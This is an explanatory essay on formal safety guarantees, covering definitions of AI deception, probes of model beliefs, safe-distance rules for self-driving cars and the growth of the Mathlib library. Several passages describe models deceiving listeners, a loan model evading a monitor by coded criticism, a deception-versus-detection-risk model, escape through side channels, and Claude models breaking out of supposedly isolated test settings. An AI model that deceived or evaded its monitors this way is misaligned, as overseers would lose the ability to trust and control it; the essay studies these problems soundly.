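The intention test needs care when an agent has several reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

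In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and any one of these benefits alone would not be enough. Guaranteeing only the tax deduction might not change her decision, so the simple test could miss it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes Y such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

where π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and U is the agent's utility. In the war game, the two sides are 2.9 and 3.0. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality, which keeps out side effects such as the charity's newsletter. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring them about.

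### Accounts that leave out intention

Since researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, some of them define deception by its effects. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrow a more detailed account from the study of animal signals. In their version, a signal is deceptive under three conditions:

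- The receiver's action benefits the signaler, or could do so.
- The action is rational given what the receiver believes after the signal.
- That belief conflicts with what the signaler believes.

The signalling definition removes intention but not belief, so someone still has to determine what the signaler believes. It also gives an odd result in a Jean-Paul Sartre story discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the comrade is elsewhere. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him and release Ibbieta. The guards' belief conflicted with Ibbieta's, and their acting on it benefited him, so the signalling definition counts this as deception. Under the causal-game and traditional definitions, Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about the comrade's location,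 because their belief was true.

The causal-game definition in turn covers cases that signalling leaves out. The doctor's figures did not create the patient's belief about herbs, so they are not a deceptive signal. Michael had no belief about the bridge, so Gertrude's belief could not conflict with his.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure only what happens to the listener. They list the relevant facts as φ, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and estimate how likely the listener thinks each one is before and after a conversation. If the speaker makes n statements, the "belief misalignment" is

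(‖φ − b_after‖ − ‖φ − b_before‖) / n

where ‖ ‖ adds up the differences over all the facts. Suppose a small house has no garage, and a buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is spacious and 0.5 that it has a garage. The total error is 1. The seller calls the house spacious, which raises the first probability to 0.9 and the error to 1.4, so the misalignment is 0.4.

Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations between language models. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.788) than with a count of false statements (0.609). Abdulhai and colleagues report that eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, deceived in about 26% of their turns without being instructed to. Those models are now old, so the rate matters less than the measure's usefulness in training. Penalising misalignment in a house-selling task reduced one model's score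 to 0.11, from 0.49 for the standard version, but also reduced its success at the task from 0.53 to 0.40. These figures depend on how well another language model estimated the listener's beliefs.

### Hard cases

The causal-game definition, the signalling definition and belief misalignment often disagree, as a comparison of six cases shows:

| Case | Causal game | Signalling | Belief misalignment |
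|---|---|---|---|
| True but misleading statement | Deception if the speaker wants to influence a decision | Deception if the speaker could gain | Positive |
| Silence about a defect | Deception if its purpose is to influence a decision | Deception if it creates a belief and the speaker could gain | Zero if the listener's beliefs stay the same |
| Role-played lie, when the listener knows | Not deception | Not deception | Zero |
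| Flattery | Deception if its purpose is to influence a decision and the speaker doesn't believe it | Deception if the speaker could gain and doesn't believe it | Positive if the listener believes it and it is false |
| Honest error | Not deception | Not deception | Positive |
| Speaker with no stable beliefs | Possibly deception | Unclear | Depends only on the listener |

Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that her ex has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true but misleading, because she went out with her ex last night. A test for false statements would miss this, while all three accounts can catch it because they depend on what John believes afterwards.

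Suppose a seller doesn't mention a leaking roof. In a causal game, saying nothing is one of the seller's possible decisions. If the seller would be equally happy to mention the leak once the sale was certain, the silence was meant to secure the sale and counts as deception. If the seller would still say nothing, to save time, the silence isn't deception. Belief misalignment is zero in both cases if the buyer assumed from the start that the roof was sound. Training an assistant only to reduce this measure would therefore not teach it to correct users' mistakes before they act on them.

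A theatre audience doesn't act on an actor's lies, so nobody is deceived. Role play is harder to classify in tests of AI systems, because researchers have often had to invent a fictional scenario to get an assistant to deceive at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive someone or following an instruction to play a deceptive character. A causal game doesn't settle this, because if the victim exists only in the prompt, the result depends on whether the person who draws the game includes the victim as an agent.

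Researchers disagree about whether flattery counts as deception, partly because they want definitions for different purposes. Chen and colleagues include it in a survey of everything that might mislead people. Smith and colleagues leave it out because developers can measure flattery directly and train models to do less of it, whereas a model that deceives strategically might undermine the measurement.

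Belief misalignment counts honest errors as deception because it compares the listener's beliefs with the facts, regardless of what the speaker believes. In the experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues, the speaker's instructions contained the true facts, which left less room for honest mistakes, but assistants in ordinary use aren't given the facts this way. Chen and colleagues exclude most invented facts from their definition, but they include a falsehood if it recurs in similar situations, becomes more likely when it benefits the system, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

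Under the causal-game definition, a speaker doesn't believe a statement if its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. A model with no stable beliefs therefore always meets the requirement that the speaker not believe the statement. Whether the model deceives then depends on whether it intends to influence the listener's decision, and that intention may be just as unstable.

### Tying the definitions to a trained network

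Proving that an assistant never deceives its user requires specifying which features of a trained network count as its beliefs and intentions. One option is to rely on behaviour. Ward and colleagues say a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is certain. They prove that this agrees with their utility-based definition for an agent that always responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. Nobody has shown that a language model meets these conditions.

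They tried the test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, its first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

In a second example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to make it certain that the user would know how to make C-4,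 but it also gave the model new information. A proof would need a way to make the outcome certain without also changing what the model knows about the text.

The other option is to look for beliefs inside the network. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then calculated

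margin = Σ (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

over a set of questions. A positive margin means that the probe generally scores true answers as more factual.

The margin was positive at the start of a conversation but became negative after a user announced "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed. Lampinen and colleagues then trained a more robust probe that included opposite-day examples, but it also failed in longer conversations. During one about AI consciousness, its scores reversed for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. This happened even when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

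Suppose someone defined belief using the first probe and proved that an assistant never gives an answer that the probe scores as non-factual. The assistant could still give false answers on opposite day without violating the theorem. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their results make it harder to guarantee a model's behaviour from its internal representations.

The reversal is also hard to interpret. The model may have changed its beliefs, in which case a false answer would be an honest error. Or it may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, and the probe may track what fits the role. Smith and colleagues describe the same difficulty with prompts that seem to change a model's beliefs. An honest answer can then look like a lie because it contradicts the model's earlier statements.

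Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't properly evaluate a detector of strategic deception, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One reason is that a learned reflex can look like planned deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then play in the garden. It might understand what its owner will think, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. The causal-game definition doesn't distinguish these, because in both cases the dog whines to get the owner to open the door. Smith and colleagues would distinguish the two cases by testing whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

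Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that learned to evaluate loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. This could be deliberate concealment or a habit that training happened to reward. Both the model's written reasoning and its responses to changed circumstances can provide evidence, although Smith and colleagues doubt that written reasoning will always be enough. They think the beliefs and goals of current models may be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one correct description. In that case, better probes would not solve the problem, and people would have to choose a definition for its usefulness.

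### Proofs that don't define deception

Current verification of what AI agents may do covers typed actions, which are structured commands such as a request to change a file, and Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, place non-deception outside its scope. Other formal work includes deception but takes it as given. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model strategic deception as a choice between two actions, one labelled deceptive and the other honest. The honest action is worth V_H to the agent. The deceptive one is worth V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone catches the agent, where V_S > V_H > V_F. The agent prefers to deceive if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below

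p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

If the values are 10 for success, 6 for honesty and −10 for failure, the threshold is 4/20 = 0.2. Suppose the true chance of getting caught is 0.3. Deception is then worth only 4 on average, so honesty is better. But the agent can only hold beliefs within a fixed range, and Xu and colleagues prove that its long-run behaviour depends on where that range lies. Three invented ranges illustrate this:

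| Chances the agent can believe in | Actions that can persist | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Deceptive only | However often it gets caught, its estimate never rises above 0.15 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Both | An agent that is always honest never learns the true risk, so it could still believe in a chance of 0.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Honest only | Even its lowest estimate is above 0.2 |

With the middle range, honesty can be stable but constant deception can't, because an agent that keeps deceiving learns that the risk is 0.3. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if every action that can be stable in this sense is aligned. They call this definition much more concrete than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

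The theorem is concrete only after somebody has sorted the actions into deceptive and honest ones. The model contains no listener and no false belief. If the deceptive action were called "speeding" and the honest one "driving at the limit", the proof would be the same. The theorem could still be useful to a developer who already had a definition, because it identifies which beliefs about risk would make an agent avoid deception. But an assistant produces text instead of choosing between two labelled actions, so the developer would need that definition to decide which texts are deceptive and when the assistant has been caught.

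## Formal models of the environment

A definition of deception needs a model of the listener, and a guarantee about anything else outside the computer needs a model of that too. Such a world model has to state four things:

- **States:** the situations that can arise, such as the position and speed of every car on a stretch of road.
- **Observations and actions:** what the system can detect and do. A self-driving car may be able to measure the distance to a parked van but not to see the child behind it.
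- **Transitions:** how one state leads to another, for example how far a car travels while it brakes.
- **The behaviour of other people and machines:** what the system may assume they won't do, such as reversing on a motorway.

Engineers already have exact definitions of distance, speed and braking, yet self-driving cars still lack safety proofs. This suggests that missing definitions are not the only obstacle to such proofs.

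### Ways to describe change

A transition system is a set of states with a list of possible steps between them. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a method for predicting when an AI system will break a rule, uses one for a traffic law. When the light is green and nothing is in the way, a car must start within 100 time units. In simplified notation:

```
idle    → wait(100)  if the light is green, the road is clear and the car is still
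wait(i) → idle       if the car starts
wait(i) → wait(i-1)  if the car is still and i > 0
wait(0) → violation  if the car is still
```

A computer can search the 103 states for a path to `violation`. A transition system can express which events may happen and in what order, but not how likely they are, and it represents time only in whole steps.

In a Markov process, the probability of each step depends only on the current state. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 0.001 chance of stepping out in any given second. The chance that this happens within a minute is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. A guarantee that bounds a risk needs probabilities like the 0.001, which somebody has to supply. The state must also include everything that affects these probabilities. If people grow impatient, a model that leaves out how long the pedestrian has waited will give the wrong risk.

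A hybrid automaton models a system that switches between modes, with differential equations for the motion in each mode and rules for when the mode changes. A car might have a "respond" mode, in which its speed can still rise, and a "brake" mode, in which its speed falls. Such a model could have included the relay that takes 20 milliseconds to open, which the motor theorem left out. A basic hybrid automaton has no probabilities. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a bad state, so people restrict the models or help with the proofs.

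### A safe distance between two cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known formal rule for self-driving cars. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it, and the only way to avoid ever being surrounded is not to drive. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

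One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The smallest safe distance to the car in front is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, and then brakes only at b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

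With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

Different constants change the result considerably:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The response time is 1 s | 56.5 m |
| The rear car can count on braking at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |

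The rear car's developer can limit a in software and measure ρ. b_min is partly an assumption about the world, because it depends on the road surface as well as the brakes. b_max is entirely an assumption, because the developer can't know what brakes the front car will have. If the rear car keeps a distance of 40.4 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the worst case is a collision at about 23 km/h, even though every step of the proof is correct.

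A very large b_max would make such surprises rarer, but cars would leave gaps too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the constants, because these values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

The proof that the rule works covers, in turn, each moment when the distance becomes unsafe. From that moment, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, and then it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. There is enough room for this response because the distance was safe just before. A collision can only follow an unsafe distance, so the rear car never hits the front car as long as the assumptions hold.

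The original derivation of the minimum safe distance contained a small error. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected it and credited Thusitha Parakrama with finding it. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, modelled RSS as a hybrid system and proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars in one lane don't collide. Their proof uses the invariant that the rear car can always stop before the point where the front car would stop.

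Strauss and Mitsch also derived monitors from the model. A monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. If the front car lost speed faster than b_max, the monitor would report that the proof no longer applied. By then it might be too late to avoid a crash, but engineers would at least learn which assumption was wrong.

### A standard list of assumptions

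IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), lists what a car's safety model must assume about other road users. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each driving scenario, the standard names the quantities that need a limit.

| Scenario | Other road user | Limits to assume |
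|---|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | The one in front | Strongest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | The one alongside | Greatest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between two road users | The one behind | Greatest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Approaching a crossing | A pedestrian | Greatest speed, fastest turn, longest response time |

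The assumptions are written with symbols such as b_max, and somebody still has to choose their values. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. Under a German rule, vehicles in front are assumed to brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency.

Pedestrian speed is an example of how hard the choice can be. In the studies the working group reviewed, the average walking speed was about 1.5 m/s, but the maximum in one group of studies was 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In two seconds, a person covers 3 metres at the first speed and almost 25 at the second. A car programmed to allow for every pedestrian sprinting into the road could hardly drive through a town.

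*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves such refinement to regulators and manufacturers. It also leaves open how the choice should depend on where a car is meant to drive.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic. IEEE has since issued guidance on choosing values and, in a 2025 amendment, added lane changes and more types of road user.

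A car can use all the listed assumptions and still be dangerous. According to the IEEE working group's page (*WG*), the standard doesn't cover perception and prediction errors and doesn't guarantee overall safety. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard contains no test of conformity and doesn't ensure that conforming cars are safe with each other.

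Two systems can each be safe with a reference system but unsafe with each other. For example, suppose two points on a plane are safe together if they are at most a distance δ apart. Two new points can each be δ away from a reference point, on opposite sides. Both are safe with the reference point, but they are 2δ apart and so unsafe with each other. Similarly, two new cars could each be safe around a reference car that never brakes harder than 8 m/s², but still collide with each other because one of them brakes at 10 m/s².

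Li and colleagues suggest that a regulator publish a set of reference agents and accept only newcomers that are safe with every group the reference set would allow. With one reference agent, only that agent qualifies. Adding reference agents rules out more of the dangerous newcomers, so more of the others qualify.

### Traffic law in formal logic

Traffic law is another source of specifications, though *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes the rules as "often fuzzy and subject to interpretation". Researchers mostly translate these rules into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within 100 time units" to ordinary logic. Some versions also measure by how much a car obeys or breaks a rule. If the safe distance is 40.4 m, a car at 45 m obeys the rule with a margin of 4.6 m, and a car at 38 m breaks it by 2.4 m.

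*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys work on formalizing traffic rules. Researchers have formalized German rules for motorways and intersections, and have used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove properties of a safe-distance rule. Encoding a whole traffic code is laborious, so they usually start with a small part.

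Formalization also exposes conflicts between rules. A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, so a program that treats both "don't cross the line" and "don't hit anything" as absolute has no permitted action. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that a car breaks the less important one when two conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts in advance by running the formal versions of several rules together.

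A formalized traffic code doesn't automatically apply in other countries. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is international, but *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) explains that each country has to turn it into national law. A formal model has to capture the legal meaning of a sign or a painted line, which in Germany is set out in a national regulation.

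AI systems can do some of the translation. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that GPT-4 translated about 73% of a set of traffic rules correctly. Newer models probably do better, but they can't settle which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

### Why proofs about real driving are still rare

RSS describes motion formally, but it takes the distance to the car in front as given. In a real car, software has to estimate that distance from cameras and other sensors, usually with neural networks. Manas and colleagues note that small changes to an image can make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would require a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and no such definition exists.

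The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle. Four numbers can describe a car's position, direction and speed. A grid with 100 values for each number has 100 million cells for one car and 10^16 for two. Li and colleagues explain that exact methods for finding every state the cars could reach have therefore worked only for a few agents or for specially structured problems. Faster methods calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain each car's future positions, but the region soon grows too large to be useful.

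It is also hard to connect a proof about one component to the safety of the whole car. Under the international standard ISO 21448, developers should turn a risk target for the vehicle into targets for its parts, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard is vague about how to do so.

Testing can't easily replace a formal model of the environment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving, and calculate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles. Even then, a car with exactly that rate would have about a 37% chance of getting through a billion hours without a fatal accident. Changing even one line of the planning software would also mean repeating the test.

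Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but the simulator has to predict correctly how people react. A simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one version of the software may be wrong about a new version, if the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't model their confusion. Evidence that a world model is accurate for one system therefore doesn't show that it is accurate for another. The problem is worse for an AI system that searches for unusual plans, because it is more likely to find situations that nobody modelled.

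### The dispute over physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson argues that, in the near future, proofs won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. He is responding partly to Tegmark and Omohundro, who hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous pathogens and for drones that fly only with a proof of safety.

Dickson's premise is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but had no proof that the rover would land. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

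Omohundro replies that engineers build reliable bridges with models whose limits they know, and that a computer could check whether a design follows the engineers' rules. Another supporter points to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that researchers partly verified. That proof assumes the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, so it is conditional, like the proof of RSS. A critic argues that bridge-building rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it fall, and a hostile AI system might do the same.

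The next premise is that the worst threats are too complicated to model. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has some 36 trillion cells. Omohundro proposes proving something much narrower, such as that a synthesis machine will refuse any DNA sequence without a digital signature from a safety authority. That proof would require no biology. This is a good answer for the machine, but the authority still has to decide which sequences are harmful, and the proof doesn't cover the authority's mistakes.

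Dickson also argues that nobody could measure the starting conditions for such a simulation. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. However, a proof doesn't always need a detailed simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E stays constant, so its distance x from the resting point always satisfies

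|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

where k is the stiffness of the spring. One number about the start gives a limit that holds forever. RSS works similarly, because it bounds what other cars can do without predicting what they will do. Critics doubt that anyone will find such a simple quantity for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro accepts that their behaviour may be unpredictable and proposes to put provable limits on what they can affect.

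Dickson also assumed that AI would help too late. Dickson expected AI to get better at proofs but saw little sign that it would soon produce accurate models of physics or biology. AI did get better at proofs in 2026, but the new results don't show that it can supply the missing models, because they concern mathematics and software, where the models already existed.

The last premise concerns checking that a machine matches the one in the proof. A buyer can't easily do this for a DNA machine, even if the proof is valid, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out which system is answering. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it, together with signed records of how each part was made. Such hardware would make substitution harder, but Dickson seems right that physical inspection remains necessary, at least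 for the factory where the hardware is made.

The two sides also disagree about how certain a guarantee must be. Defenders of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework point out that it requires a bound on risk, not zero risk. Dickson answers that a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon is far too high, and that proving the chance is very low requires nearly as good a model as proving it is zero. Dickson's argument is the stronger one for broad claims about viruses or persuasion, but the assumptions behind a lock, a signature check or a braking rule are few enough for people to list and test.

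### Attacks that a proof doesn't cover

Dougherty, one of the researchers behind FVSpec, accepts much of this criticism but still favours formal methods. Once a proof rules out mismatches between a program and its specification, an attacker has to exploit the world-specification gap or a side channel, such as the time a computation takes.

Suppose a program compares a typed password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. Engineers can prove that it accepts only the correct password. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who measures the time can find the letters one by one. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while trying every combination could take about 209 billion.

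Engineers can add time to the model and prove that every guess takes equally long. An attacker may then measure the computer's power consumption instead. In another attack, called Rowhammer, the attacker reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The usual model of a program assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, so a proof in that model does not rule out the attack.

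Dougherty treats proofs as one layer of defence among several. Proofs could make power grids and other infrastructure harder for an AI system to attack. They could also help contain an AI system by allowing it to act only by submitting programs with proofs that the programs meet a specification. An extremely capable system might still escape through a side channel. Dougherty doesn't propose to prove that the AI itself is correct, and thinks that a specification of human values would fail if a system searched it for flaws.

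### Software compared with open settings

The most detailed world models describe computers. *Escaping the Quicksand*, by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, lists formal models of Arm and RISC-V processors, the C and Rust programming languages, internet protocols, and hypervisors, which isolate operating systems running on the same machine. Engineers can test a suitable model against the system it describes, as AWS does with Cedar. If a processor does something that its model forbids, either the processor or the model is wrong, and engineers can repeat the test until they know which.

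Even here, the models have gaps. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that each success took a substantial group of researchers many years. Two parts of the compiler GCC make incompatible assumptions about pointers, the values a program uses to locate data in memory. One part assumes that it matters how the program obtained a pointer, and the other treats pointers as plain numbers. Without a precise definition, both assumptions became established, and correcting such a mismatch later can take too much work.

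The internet is much harder to model than one computer because it contains millions of machines whose software outsiders cannot inspect. Suppose a guarantee requires that an AI agent never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Each request the agent sends may be harmless on its own, and a proof would have to account for a bug that nobody has found.

A model of a workplace also has to include people. An agent that answers a company's email affects what the staff know, whom they trust and what they do next, and there is no agreed list of variables for any of these. ARIA is funding a common language for writing world models, but a language doesn't determine what a model of an office should contain. There is also no single measurable limit, comparable to b_max, on how badly a colleague might misunderstand a message.

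Developers can avoid some of this by cutting an AI system off from the outside, so that the world model only has to describe a closed computer. The isolation is then an assumption, which can be false. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in settings that the developers wrongly believed were cut off from the internet.

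## How the mathematics library Mathlib was built, paid for and kept consistent

Formal definitions of harm, deception and safe driving exist, but they are in separate papers with different notations, and nobody maintains them as one formal vocabulary. Mathematicians have built such a vocabulary for their subject in Mathlib, the library used in the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib contains more than 100,000 definitions. People can use any of them together, and its contributors put much of their effort into keeping them compatible.

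### From 15,000 lines to 1.9 million

Leonardo de Moura started the Lean proof assistant in 2013, and it originally came with its own mathematical library. In the summer of 2017, developers moved much of that library into a separate project, which became Mathlib. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl of Carnegie Mellon University led the project early on. According to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020), newcomers came for the documentation, the live chat and the focus on classical mathematics, the ordinary kind in which every statement is either true or false. Many of them were pure mathematicians by training, which was unusual for a proof assistant.

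Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines of code to 140,000 in its first two years. By then it had 73 contributors and 11 maintainers, who decide what goes in. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, reported 1.9 million lines in August 2025. The early counts leave out blank lines and comments, so growth may have been somewhat slower than the figures suggest. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counted 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions in October 2025, many of them generated by software. A June 2026 talk about Lean reported more than 270,000 theorems and over 750 contributors.

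Two older libraries were still larger than Mathlib in 2025. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) dates the Mizar system to 1973 and the proof assistant Isabelle to 1986. Mizar's library had 3.7 million lines and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs had 4.8 million. About half of the Archive's articles analyse particular algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues consider Mizar's arguably the larger library of mathematics.

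The Archive works like a journal, to which authors submit separate entries. Entries can build on each other, but two on the same subject don't have to share a definition, so somebody who needs both may first have to prove that the definitions agree. Mizar's library also grows article by article, though it has had compulsory review since 2006 and uses software to look for duplicate results. Mathlib's contributors try to make every new piece fit everything already there. Size is a poor measure of what a library is good for. Rocq's main mathematical library has only about 150,000 lines, yet Rocq's users have formalized results as hard as the four colour theorem.

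### One library with one general definition of each notion

According to Rothgang, all of Mathlib is kept as a single library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. If two areas used different definitions of a limit, a theorem from one would be hard to apply in the other.

Contributors therefore agree on one preferred definition for most notions and make it as general as they can. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* gives the example of manifolds, curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere. A textbook may assume that they have finitely many dimensions, but Mathlib's can have infinitely many. A theorem about Mathlib's manifolds then applies to every special case, so nobody has to prove it again for spheres. But a reader who only wants to know about spheres has to understand a much more abstract definition.

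Fitting definitions together is also harder in a proof assistant than on paper. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two points. A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets are open, which is enough to define continuity. Every distance determines a topology, so the plane can get its topology either from the distances between its points or from combining the topologies of two number lines. Mathematicians treat the results as the same because they are provably equal. Lean doesn't automatically use such a proof, so a theorem about one version may not apply to the other until somebody supplies the proof. Mathlib's contributors solved this by including in every metric space a topology and a proof that it matches the distance, so that both routes give the same topology by definition.

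### Review and automatic checks

Because Lean can't check whether a definition is good, Mathlib has required review of every change from the start. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which anyone may comment on and experienced reviewers may recommend. A maintainer has to approve the change before a program adds it to the library. In the year before August 2025, reviewers had recommended about a third of the changes that maintainers accepted.

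According to Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers*, the maintainers usually have research-level knowledge of some field and choose new maintainers themselves, for renewable two-year terms. Reviewers check that a definition means what a mathematician would expect and that other people can build on it. They also teach newcomers how to write code that lasts, since a correct submission can still cause problems for later users.

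Software takes over the more mechanical part of the job. van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, describe some of the early linters, programs that look for suspicious code. Rapid growth was threatening to overwhelm the maintainers, and some mistakes were easy to miss by eye. By August 2025, Mathlib and the libraries it depends on had 53 linters. They include checks for these problems:

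- **Missing documentation.** Every definition needs an explanation in ordinary language. In 2020, this was the most common fault that the linters found.
- **Unused assumptions.** If a theorem assumes that n is positive but its proof never uses this, the theorem also holds without the assumption.
- **Subtraction of natural numbers.** In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. A prototype linter warns authors who may have forgotten this.

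The subtraction check can catch a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Most of the other checks concern style, speed or ease of maintenance, so human reviewers are still mainly responsible for checking meaning.

### Rewriting what is already there

Mathlib's maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely, however Lean or the rest of the library changes. A new version of Lean appears every month, and contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize existing code. When they rename a definition, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning that gives the new name, so other projects have time to update.

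Mathlib's biggest rewrite was needed when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, because the two are incompatible. A program translated what it could, and contributors started on the rest in late 2022. They moved about a million lines in ten months, or roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, they left notes on problems they hadn't solved and continued. More than 5,000 of these notes remained at the end, and about 1,500 were still there in 2025.

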